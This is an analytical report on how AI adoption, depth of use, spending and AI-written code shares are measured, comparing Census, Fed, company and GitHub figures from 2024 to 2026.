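Only 2.0% of firms said that AI had reduced their total employment over the previous six months, and 2.3% said it had increased it, compared with 2.6% and 2.8% two years earlier. Tabarrok takes this as unusually direct evidence that AI has had little effect on jobs, and notes that weighting by employment gives nearly the same result. The evidence is strong on layoffs but weaker on hiring, since a firm that would have hired more people without AI may well report no change. The two rounds also cover different groups, because many firms in the later one count as users only under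 the wider wording, and a firm that uses AI just for its advertisements has little reason to change its headcount.

Firms that use AI in more functions or invest more in changing their operations tend to perform better commercially, but they are more likely to report cuts in employment. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks has no significant link to cuts once *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* controls for those two factors. These are correlations, and a successful firm may have more money and staff to devote to AI. Jarmin, of the Census Bureau, warns that it is difficult to establish cause and effect from such surveys.

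### Why workers and executives report more use

Allen's figure of 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey that has asked about generative AI since August 2024. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the survey also asks for each worker's detailed occupation and uses it to select the job's ten most important tasks. Respondents can then say which of those tasks they use AI for without going through a list of thousands.

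The share of workers counted as AI users depends heavily on how often they must use it to qualify. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their job at all, 35.2% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. All three shares had grown by about a third in a year.

Later surveys mostly find higher rates. The Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) cites about 43% from the same survey. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports a Census Bureau household survey finding that about 55% of workers use AI on the job. That is more than twice the 25% rate the Bureau publishes for firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a monitor that tracks many surveys, has three sources on work use. Two show continued growth toward 50%, while the third shows a recent fall.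 The monitor also reports that 62% of people used generative AI for work or private purposes in May 2026, though only about a quarter of users did so every day.

The 78% comes from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior executives and weights their answers by employment. The survey's rate for large language models alone is 54%. Other measures based on executives' answers or on spending are also high. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four countries use AI, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026.

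Allen thinks the gaps probably arise mainly because the surveys sample different groups and count different things. Firms with 250 or more workers make up 27.4% of the executive survey's sample but only 2.2% of the Census sample. A random sample of workers also contains many employees of large firms, because large firms employ so many people.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment, which raises the rate from 18% to 32%. Weighting therefore explains only 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' 78%. The other 46 points remain even though both rates now describe the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

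The Census supplement and the worker survey also conflict. Firms that say their workers use AI for tasks employ 41% of the workforce, and 41% of workers say they use generative AI. For both figures to be right, every worker in those firms would have to use AI and nobody elsewhere could use it. Even counting only people who used it in the past week, about 86% of the workers in those firms would have to be users. The Census survey leaves out government offices and people who work for themselves, but that can hardly explain so large a discrepancy. Either the firms miss much of what their workers do, or the worker surveys overcount users.

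Allen gives several reasons why answers might differ even about the same firm:

- Respondents to the Census survey may think it asks only about substantial use. The old wording encouraged that reading, and firms may have kept the habit.
- An executive may know of projects that the person who fills in the Census form has never heard of.
- Senior leaders may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI, since investors and boards expect it. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, worries about security may have pushed answers the other way.
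- Employees may use AI without permission. Allen doubts that this still explains much, because the executives themselves report such high rates.

The last point is not conclusive for the Census survey, whose respondents may know less than the executives do. Undercounting by firms probably explains a good part of the gap, since several separate surveys of workers find rates above 40%. Workers can also undercount. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that people may not think of spelling checkers, autocomplete and AI built into other software as generative AI.

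Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of US businesses that have adopted AI, and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI. The executive survey gives a reasonable upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work.

### European rates

In the European Union, 8% of enterprises used AI in 2023. The share rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025, according to official statistics cited in *The Agentic Economy* (2026). Denmark had the highest rate in 2025, at 42%. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025.

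For a time these figures suggested that European firms were ahead of American ones in adopting AI, although surveys of workers showed the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the contradiction to differences in the survey questions. The main European survey covers a wide range of uses, including marketing, while the Census Bureau then asked only about AI used in producing goods and services. After the Bureau widened its question, the US rate was about 18% at the end of 2025, close to the European rate of 20%.

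The two rates still can't be compared directly because they cover different ranges of firm size. The EU survey leaves out businesses with fewer than ten workers, whereas about 57% of US firms have fewer than five. One international survey of executives, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks, asked firms in seven countries the same questions between May and July 2026. US firms reported the highest adoption, ahead of those in the UK, Germany, Australia and Canada, and firms in Mexico and South Africa reported the lowest.

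European workers and employers also report different levels of AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares two surveys from 2024, one of workers interviewed face to face and one of enterprises surveyed online. In some groups of firms, employers report a lot of AI use and workers very little, probably because the systems run in the background. In a smaller number of groups, workers report a lot and employers very little, which suggests employees have started using chatbots on their own initiative.

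### Expected use and actual use

The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares the answers with the use that firms reported six months later. At first, adoption was slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and most recently close to their expectations.

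TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that in the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% said they were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

On average, firms' predictions came within 2 percentage points of actual AI use, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. Always predicting no change would have been about as accurate, because the national rate rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about 2 points every six months. The forecast from late 2025 is better evidence that firms can predict adoption, because adoption rose by roughly 3 points and they missed it by only about 1.

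Firms' expectations may be more useful as an early sign of a change in pace. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024. Actual use began to grow faster about six months later, at the beginning of 2025.

The change of wording also complicates these comparisons. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 14% of firms expected to use AI in producing goods or services within six months. By the following April, 19.8% of firms were using AI, but that figure counts use in any business function. Comparing the two figures would make adoption appear to have far exceeded expectations, even if every firm had predicted its own use correctly.

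An accurate national forecast can also hide mistakes by individual firms. If 5% of firms planned to start using AI but did not, and a different 5% started without having planned to, the national forecast would still be correct. The errors cancel less well within some industries. At the end of 2025, firms in finance and professional services, where adoption was already high, underestimated how much their use would grow by the following spring.

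## Measuring how deeply AI is built into work

Once most firms have tried AI, nearly all further change happens inside firms already counted as users, so adoption rates don't measure it. In the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, 78% of the workforce has an employer that uses AI, so that share can rise by at most 22 percentage points. Use within firms has far more room to grow, since more than half of the adopters in the Census supplement used AI in three or fewer of 15 business functions.

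The adoption rate leaves out how deeply AI is built into a company's work. For example, imaginary insurers A and B each have 1,000 employees. Insurer A has bought chatbot licences for most of its staff. Insurer B has bought none, but its claims department relies on AI software that reads every claim as it arrives.

| Measure | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Yes | Yes |
| Licences | 800 | 0 |
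| Weekly active users | 300 | 10 |
| Volume of use | 6,000 messages a week | 50,000 claims a week |
| Type of task | Polishing emails, looking things up | Sorting claims, checking for fraud |
| Spending per employee | $24 a month | $60 a month |
| Integration into core processes | Work continues if the tool fails | Claims stop if the software fails |

Insurer A leads on active users, but Insurer B leads on every measure that suggests the business has changed, so one measure isn't enough to judge depth. The most common mistake is to count licences as use. In the table, 80% of Insurer A's staff have licences, but only 30% open the tool in a given week.

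### How use spreads after a firm buys ChatGPT

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. ChatGPT Enterprise is the version of the chatbot that an employer pays for and manages centrally. The study counts each organisation's weekly messages, active users and output tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces). All five authors work for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

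Total output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had bought the product by June 2025. If the June 2025 total is 1, existing customers reached about 4 and new customers added about 3, so each group accounts for about half of the growth. Counting customers would not have measured the half that came from existing ones.

Growth sped up in early 2026 in every group of customers, however long ago they had bought the product. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected all customers at once, because if use had deepened only as staff gradually learned what the tool was good for, growth would have sped up later among recent buyers than among early ones. Better models are an obvious possible cause, though the study does not test this. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, explains little of the growth, since ChatGPT and similar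 tools produced most of the tokens.

A fourfold rise in tokens does not mean that AI did four times as much work. If a new model writes answers twice as long, the token count doubles even if requests stay the same.

The study also has users' job titles at 1,764 organisations, and looks at use there six months after purchase. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly active users, executives, founders and partners 9%, and finance and marketing staff about 5% each. By seniority, managers and directors were the largest group, at 24%. Early-career workers were the heaviest users, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average. The percentages are shares of users, not adoption rates, because the researchers did not know how many people each firm employed in each role.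 Managers' large share could therefore reflect high adoption of ChatGPT or just the number of managers employed.

The ranking of tasks depends on whether one counts people or messages. In a typical week, more than half of active users wrote documentation or technical text and nearly half did technical digital work, and both kinds of work produced large shares of the messages. Legal questions and market research were also common among users but produced few messages. Message counts may not reflect a task's value to a firm, since one question about a contract could be worth more than fifty rewritten emails, depending on the stakes.

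A change in the type of task can show deeper use even if the number of users stays the same. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that over seven months, the share of Claude sessions spent on debugging (finding and fixing errors in code) fell by nearly half. People increasingly had Claude carry out whole jobs, such as deploying and running code, analysing data or writing documents.

### Intensive and light adopters

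Chatterji and colleagues linked their ChatGPT usage records to the financial accounts of US listed companies to find out which firms use ChatGPT most. The median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 at other listed firms. They then split the adopters in half by output tokens per employee. The heavier users had higher revenue and a higher market value per employee, while the lighter users looked much like firms with no ChatGPT Enterprise account. The gap in market value remained after the researchers adjusted for industry and size.

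The evidence gets weaker when the study considers several characteristics of a firm together, because revenue per employee then has no significant link with any of the four measures of intensity. The clearest pattern is that larger firms use ChatGPT less per employee, although they are more likely to adopt it. That may reflect the kind of staff they employ. A supermarket chain, for example, has thousands of shelf stackers who have little use for a chatbot. Even where intensive users perform better, their performance could explain their heavy use, because a firm with high revenue per employee can more easily afford it.

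Chatterji and colleagues conclude that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment". A firm with access still has to find worthwhile uses, persuade staff to adopt them and fit the tool into how people work. The differences they found between workers and between firms with the same product suggest that many firms are still at this stage. Their data don't show how far any firm has got, because the data include neither the finished work nor its effect on productivity.

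The data also come from a single supplier. A firm without a ChatGPT Enterprise account may still use Claude, its employees' personal accounts or a product built on OpenAI's models. Some of the growth may come from customers who switched from a competitor, which would raise OpenAI's figures without increasing the economy's use of AI.

### Integration in the largest listed companies

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* tries to measure integration directly for the large US listed companies in the S&P 500 index between 2016 and 2025. The researchers extracted every paragraph containing an AI-related term from the annual reports that these companies must file with the US securities regulator. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then scored each company for each year on a five-point rubric.

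| Score | Meaning | Example from a company's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sign of current use | Everest, an insurer, expects rules on new technologies such as AI to raise its costs |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing to use it | Best Buy trains shop staff in AI so that they can help customers |
| 3 | AI works in some products or processes, with no emphasis on financial results | Fiserv uses AI in customer service and fraud prevention |
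| 4 | AI is in full use, and the company expects savings or revenue from it | FedEx uses AI to make its operations more efficient and tests parcel-sorting robots |
| 5 | AI is central to strategy and results across the business | Meta uses AI to rank content and to improve its tools for advertisers |

In 2025, 21% of companies had advanced use of AI (10% scored 4 and 11% scored 5), up from 5% in 2022. Another 18% scored 1, and the rest, about three in five, were exploring AI or using it in a limited way. Counting every company above 1 as an adopter would give an adoption rate of 82%, about four times the share with advanced use.

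The rise was much slower outside the technology sector. About 62% of technology companies scored 4 or 5 in 2025, which implies that about one in seven of the others did. The share of non-technology companies with a score of 5 grew from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025. In banking, AI use was widespread but shallow, with 85% of banks scoring exactly 3 and none scoring 5. In energy, more than half of the companies reported no current use.

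The study also compares each company's profit margin (profit as a share of revenue) across years with different scores. Across all sectors, margins were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at the early stages than with no adoption, which fits the J-curve, and about 6 points higher with deep integration.

Outside technology, companies with deep AI integration have margins 12.6 points higher, but it is hard to believe that AI caused the difference. Only 19 non-technology companies are in the top group, and a company that is doing well can afford more ambitious projects. The early dip is no longer statistically significant when the study compares companies only with others in the same sector and year, although the higher margins at score 5 remain.

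The study reports no significant link between the score and revenue per employee. In its detailed estimates, non-technology companies had about 4% less revenue per employee when they scored 2 or 3 than when they scored 1, while at scores 4 and 5 the difference was close to zero. Deeply integrated companies may therefore be more profitable without selling more per worker, for instance because they have cut other costs, or their profits may have little to do with AI.

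These scores depend on what companies choose to write for investors. The law forbids materially false statements in annual reports, which makes the reports more reliable than press releases, but companies can still largely choose what to emphasise. Investors can reward talk of AI. The study cites the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose by over 600% after it announced it would rename itself NewBird AI.

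The scores can also be too low. Apple scored 1 in every year, although it had presented AI features for its products. The restaurant chain Chipotle scored 4 in 2018 and 1 in 2020, but it is much more likely to have stopped mentioning AI in its reports than to have removed a working system within two years. Averaged by industry, the scores correlate with the Census Bureau's adoption rates (0.76) and with a measure based on business payments (0.87 in 2025). These correlations support using the scores as a guide to industries, but they do not show that the scores are right for individual companies.

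### Following the money

Spending data can be used to check surveys and company reports, because a firm that exaggerates its use of AI to investors has little reason to buy more AI than it wants. Researchers have to look at running costs rather than capital spending, however. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds almost no link between adoption and capital spending, since most companies rent AI through cloud services and only a handful build data centres.

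Spending varies far more between firms than adoption does. In July 2026, the top 1% of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The top 10% spent about $650. The top 1% spent more than 600 times as much as the typical company, which therefore spent about $12 per employee or less, not enough to buy everyone a $20 monthly subscription. An average across all firms would be far from what nearly all of them spend, because a few very large bills would dominate it.

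Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, includes figures on spending by users of Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations. According to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese news article about the prospectus, those who did not use the coding agent Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500.

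This comparison is between the average of one group and the heaviest users of another, so the gap between a typical programmer and a typical office worker must be smaller. Part of the measured gap also comes from coding agents using many more tokens on a task than a chatbot uses to answer one question. Still, the comparison suggests that heavy AI use remains mostly in software work, even inside firms that have bought AI for everyone.

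The gap may narrow as agents for other work improve. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, spread faster after its January 2026 launch than Claude Code did at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated among large customers. In the 12 months to the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that these customers brought in a combined $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each.

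The top five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Use is probably less concentrated than these figures suggest, because some customers build Claude into products they sell to other firms. A software company that buys tokens to serve thousands of clients appears as one very heavy user.

### What revenue shows about use

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that this was about 45% more than in the second quarter. These figures imply that revenue grew roughly 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second.

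Usage-based charges make up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so its revenue largely tracks how much customers use its products, which fixed subscription revenue would not. The prospectus also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, excluding individual subscribers. By the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. As with ChatGPT, much of the growth therefore came from firms already included in adoption rates.

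However, revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and prices have moved in both directions. The prospectus states that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. At that price, the same budget buys 67% more tasks, so use could rise greatly while revenue stays flat. Willison (2026) notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that enterprise customers now pay API prices, which are charged per token. A heavy user who moves from a flat fee to per-token pricing brings in more revenue without using AI more.

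The slowdown in the third quarter is hard to interpret for the same reasons. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest users peaked in July, based on payments by more than 85,000 US businesses that use the payments company Ramp. This suggests that either the pause went beyond one supplier or prices fell. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had its own problems, because customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Treating Anthropic's customers as the whole economy would count every customer who left for OpenAI as a fall in AI use.

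### Spending and benefit

Revenue does not measure how much customers gain from AI, because the supplier's revenue is the customer's cost. A firm that keeps paying a large bill usually expects to get something for it. But the people who run up the bill may not be the ones who pay it, and may have other reasons for using AI.

At Meta, an internal ranking showed which employees used the most tokens. According to SemiAnalysis' *tokenbudgeting our conversations*, staff competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by leaving agents to do research for hours just to use up tokens. Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, about 280 billion of them by one person. Meta shut the ranking down two days after the press reported it. Measured by token volume, Meta would have looked like one of the most advanced users of AI anywhere, even though some of those tokens were used only to climb the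 ranking.

Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month unless a manager approved more. The company evidently thought the tools were worth keeping but doubted that the heaviest use was worth the cost.

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a consultant said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story is second-hand, and the sum is suspiciously large, equal to about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter or nearly a third in the first.

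A firm can avoid these mistakes by tracking what it gets for its money. The insurers in the example would track the full cost of each correctly settled claim, including staff time and fixing errors. Few firms publish such figures, so researchers mostly have to use volume and spending.

### What goes with deeper use

Organisational capital is what a firm has built up in management, training, procedures and know-how. It does not appear on the balance sheet, so researchers estimate it from past spending. Chatterji and colleagues added up each listed company's earlier spending on sales, administration and general management, and wrote off 20% a year. They measured the total in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so adopting ChatGPT cannot have caused it.

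Companies with twice as much organisational capital per employee were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise in a given year. When technology companies and research-heavy industries were excluded, the link halved and was no longer statistically significant. A smaller link with past research spending remained in both samples. The study does not test whether organisational capital also leads to deeper use after a firm buys the product.

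Management also seems to matter for how often workers use AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* cites research by Christos Makridis on generative AI at work, which found that the best predictor of adoption was whether workers thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy. Workers who understood the strategy were more likely to use AI frequently. However, frequent users may also pay more attention to what management says about AI.

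Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, comes closer to establishing cause and effect. He asks whether taking up remote work during the pandemic made it easier for firms to adopt generative AI later. Modern, well-run firms might do both, so a simple comparison would not show whether one led to the other. He therefore uses differences in outside pressure, since some firms had to offer remote work because other employers in the same local labour markets did.

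By this method, a firm that raised the remote share of its job advertisements by 10 percentage points in 2021 and 2022 had a 0.4-point higher share of advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024. Across occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. The method assumes that competitors' remote jobs affected a firm's AI hiring only through its own remote work. That assumption would fail if local shortages of technical staff encouraged both competitors' remote jobs and the firm's AI hiring, as they could have. Schubert controls for earlier technology hiring and gets similar results when he uses long commuting times instead of competitors' remote jobs as the source of pressure to offer remote work.

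Remote work seems to have left firms with technology and skills that they also need to use AI. In calls with investors, executives linked remote work to spending on data systems, cloud access and security, and they mentioned the same investments when discussing generative AI. Firms that had moved to remote work also hired more people with technical and managerial skills, and firms with more of those skills adopted AI faster than others with the same potential to use it. Surprisingly, remote work's effect on AI adoption was larger among firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert suggests that these firms had found remote work inefficient and turned to automation to make up for it.

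Job advertisements capture only formal adoption. In the Census supplement, just over 1% of firms that had adopted AI had hired anyone with AI skills, so most would not appear in job advertisement data. Schubert's results probably describe the minority of firms that deliberately build AI into jobs, and they may not hold for firms where employees just started using a chatbot.

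## Estimating how much code AI writes

Programming is among the heaviest uses of AI inside firms. The usual measure of this use is the code share, the fraction of new code attributed to AI. Estimates for 2026 range from 4% to more than 80% because they differ in the unit counted, the code covered and the evidence used to show that AI was involved.

| AI share in 2026 | Unit | Code covered | Evidence of AI's part |
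|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (February) | Commits | Public projects on GitHub | Claude Code is the author |
| 5.3% (July) | Commits | 5,682 widely used open-source repositories | A marker names an AI tool |
| 10% (May) | Pull requests | 1 million open-source repositories | An agent is a co-author |
| Over 40% (September) | Pull requests | GitHub as a whole | A detectable agent wrote the first draft |
| 75% (April) | "New code" | Google | The company's own count |
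| Over 80% (May) | Merged lines | Anthropic | The company's own count |

The choice of unit for measuring code can alone account for most of that range. Suppose the team behind the shopping app records ten commits in a week. An agent writes one, an 800-line currency converter, and people write the other nine, small fixes totaling 200 lines. AI then accounts for 10% of the commits and 80% of the lines.

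### What companies attribute to AI

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Google put the share at 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, and said that its engineers approve this code. The announcement doesn't specify the unit used to measure the share, or how Google counts a suggestion that an engineer accepts and then largely rewrites.

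If the unit of measurement stayed the same, AI wrote one line of code at Google for every three other lines in 2024, one for every one in 2025 and three for every one in 2026. From 2024 to 2026, Google's total output of code could have tripled while people wrote as much as before, or stayed the same while people wrote two thirds less.

Anthropic specifies lines of code as its unit. Its records attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code became available as a research preview in February 2025.

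Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. If a researcher asks Claude for a script, runs it once and throws it away, the script counts toward the leaders' estimate but not toward the share of merged lines.

The same distinction mattered in a dispute the year before. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this had come true at Anthropic, then added that it held for many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. If the count included every script that was at all useful, the share was probably closer to 90%.

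An estimate by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and a later figure from Anthropic together suggest that Claude's share of merged lines of code rose from about half to more than four fifths in roughly seven months. The starting point is uncertain because Redwood based its estimate partly on private conversations with Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic's figure is probably too low as a measure of what Claude writes. The company says that its attribution records have gaps, and that the lines not attributed to Claude include files that no person wrote by hand. Software projects often include such files, which other programs generate. Suppose that of 1,000 merged lines, Claude wrote 800, people typed 100 and a generator produced 100. Claude's share is 80% of all lines, or 89% excluding the generated ones. If the generated lines are attributed to Claude because it ran the generator,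 its share is 90%.

Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, a French article about Anthropic's October prospectus, reports that Claude writes 90% of Claude's code. This does not establish a rise from 80% since May, because Anthropic's leaders were already using 90% for the wider count that includes scripts, and "Claude's code" may not cover everything the company merges.

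Google and Anthropic are also poor guides to how much code AI writes at other employers. Both sell coding tools, so they benefit from reporting high shares, and their engineers can use new models early. Redwood Research points out that staff may also use AI as much as possible to test their company's product or learn how to get more out of it.

### Pull requests that agents start

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), uses records from far more organisations. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The September count was 110 million, about six times the March count.

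These figures also give a rough estimate of how many pull requests agents did not start. In March, agents started about 18 million, a sixth of 110 million. If that was 17% of the total, the total was about 108 million, which leaves about 90 million that agents did not start. In September, agents started 110 million, at least 40% of the total, so the total was at most 275 million and the remainder at most 165 million.

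| Pull requests | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Started by agents | About 18 million | 110 million |
| All others | About 90 million | At most 165 million |
| Total | About 108 million | At most 275 million |

The number of other requests probably grew too. If it had stayed at 90 million, the agents' share in September would have been 55%, which GitHub would hardly have described as "more than 40%". If the share was 45%, for example, there were about 134 million other requests, about 50% more than in March. The total number of requests may have more than doubled, but a chart of the agents' share alone would give the impression that agents were displacing people's work.

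However, some of the growth in the "other" group could also come from AI. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so its count is a minimum. GitHub may not detect an agent if a developer has it write the code on a laptop and then opens the pull request in the usual way.

An agent that starts a pull request also may not write all of it. A reviewer may ask for changes that a person then makes, or may reject the request. The share gives a one-line correction the same weight as a new feature. Requests started by agents seem somewhat broader than the rest, since about 87% change more than one file, compared with 79% of requests with no detected agent.

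GitHub's commit totals also need care. The platform recorded 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026, about 2.7 times the 12.9 billion of the year before. Anthropic, writing a few months earlier, put the total for all of 2025 at roughly one billion. GitHub's 12.9 billion is about 13 times that and covers largely the same months, so the two counts must define a commit or the set of repositories differently. Comparing Anthropic's figure with GitHub's latest one would wrongly suggest that commits grew 34-fold in about a year.

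GitHub also found that new repositories with a configuration file for coding agents averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. The company calls this a correlation, and there is an obvious selection effect, since a team that sets up an agent is likely to be working on a serious project, while many new repositories are exercises that their owners soon abandon.

### Markers in open-source projects

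Open-source projects publish their code and the description attached to each commit, so outsiders can count the commits that openly disclose the use of an AI tool. A commit might list an agent as its author, credit an AI tool as co-author or assistant, or contain a signature particular to one tool. In 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most widely used open-source packages, the share of commits with such a marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

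These rates are a lower bound because AI use often leaves no marker. Autocomplete and answers copied from a chatbot add nothing to a commit's description, and developers can remove the line that an agent adds. Of the 5,682 repositories, 353 contained written instructions for coding agents, yet 125 of those had no marked commits all year. Some of these teams may never have used an agent, but others probably used one without declaring it.

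The floor applies only to the share of commits in which AI had some part. AI's share of lines could be lower, because a developer may credit Claude as co-author of a commit they mostly wrote themselves.

The count also depends on whether a tool adds a co-author line to its commits. Most of the rise in early 2026 came from lines naming Claude Code, which adds them by default. Commits with such a line rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026. A tool that added no line could have spread just as fast without changing the count.

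The marked share stayed between 4.6% and 5.3% from March to July, although agents' share of pull requests across GitHub more than doubled between March and September. The maintainers of widely used packages may have become more cautious about agents than other developers, or they may have used agents more but declared that use less often. The markers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

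The choice of projects affects the estimate more than the choice of markers. In the first half of 2026, two basic kinds of marker appeared on 0.54% of commits in fifteen large projects and on 3.57% in the wider set of repositories. Adding more kinds of marker raised the figure for the wider set only to 4.13%.

A few repository owners can also dominate an average. Among packages for Microsoft's .NET platform, 6.8% of commits over the year carried a marker, the highest rate for any large group of packages. The rate was 0.9% without the repositories owned by Microsoft and its projects. About four fifths of all active repositories had no marked commits.

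Two other counts of declared AI use give rates of the same order of magnitude. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) put Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at 4% in February 2026 and expected it to exceed 20% by the end of the year. According to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026), agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in a million open-source repositories in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026.

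Counting projects gives a much higher figure than counting commits. In a sample of 128,018 projects, 12% had files left by coding agents by late February 2026, and almost another 12% had markers on their commits. Nearly a quarter of the projects therefore showed traces of coding agents, while Claude Code wrote 4% of public commits that month.

### Detecting AI from the code itself

A statistical detector identifies AI-written code from patterns in the code itself, so it needs no marker. In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti and colleagues built one for the programming language Python. They started with human-written functions, which are short, reusable pieces of code. One language model described each function in words, and another wrote new code from the description. This gave them human and AI code for the same tasks, which they used to train a neural network to tell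 the two apart.

The researchers then applied this classifier to more than 30 million Python contributions on GitHub by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions by US developers around the end of 2024. Developers then mostly used autocomplete and chatbots, and coding agents were not yet in wide use, so a higher figure for 2026 would not mean that this estimate was too low.

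Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, and researchers have to correct for them. If s is the true AI share, d the chance that the classifier flags a function written by AI, and f the chance that it flags one written by a person, the flagged share is

F = s·d + (1 − s)·f, so s = (F − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions (d) and 5% of human-written ones (f). If it flags 30% of all functions, the corrected AI-written share is about 29%. Now suppose newer models write code more like a person's, and d falls to 60% without the researchers noticing. With the same true share, the classifier would flag about 21% of functions. The correction, still assuming d is 90%, would give 19%, so AI use would appear to have fallen by about a third because the models had improved.

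Such a classifier therefore needs new training examples whenever developers switch models. Agents make classification even harder because they read the existing code and can imitate its style, and because a person and an agent may edit the same function.

### Asking developers

Surveys can cover private code and undeclared AI use, but developers have to estimate a quantity they rarely count. Two results from late 2025 differ by a factor of about two. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and reported that AI accounted for 42% of the code they committed. DX, which measures the work of engineering teams, reported 22% of merged code.

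The wording probably explains much of the gap. Sonar's figure covers code that AI generated or assisted with, while DX's covers code that AI authored. A function that a developer typed with several autocomplete suggestions could count toward Sonar's figure but not DX's. Committed code also includes work that never merges.

Even if everyone answers accurately, a survey's average answer can differ from AI's share of all code, because it counts every developer equally. Suppose one developer commits 1,000 lines, 80% of them from AI, and another commits 100 lines, 20% of them from AI. Their average answer is 50%, but AI wrote 820 of the 1,100 lines, or 75%. If heavy users of AI also produce the most code, as seems likely, surveys will tend to understate AI's share of lines.

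### Code share and the total amount of code

A high share of AI-written code does not necessarily mean a large gain in productivity. If AI writes 90% of the code, the total amount written may have grown tenfold, with people writing as much as before, or it may not have grown at all, with people writing a tenth as much. In either case, the share does not measure how much useful work the code does.

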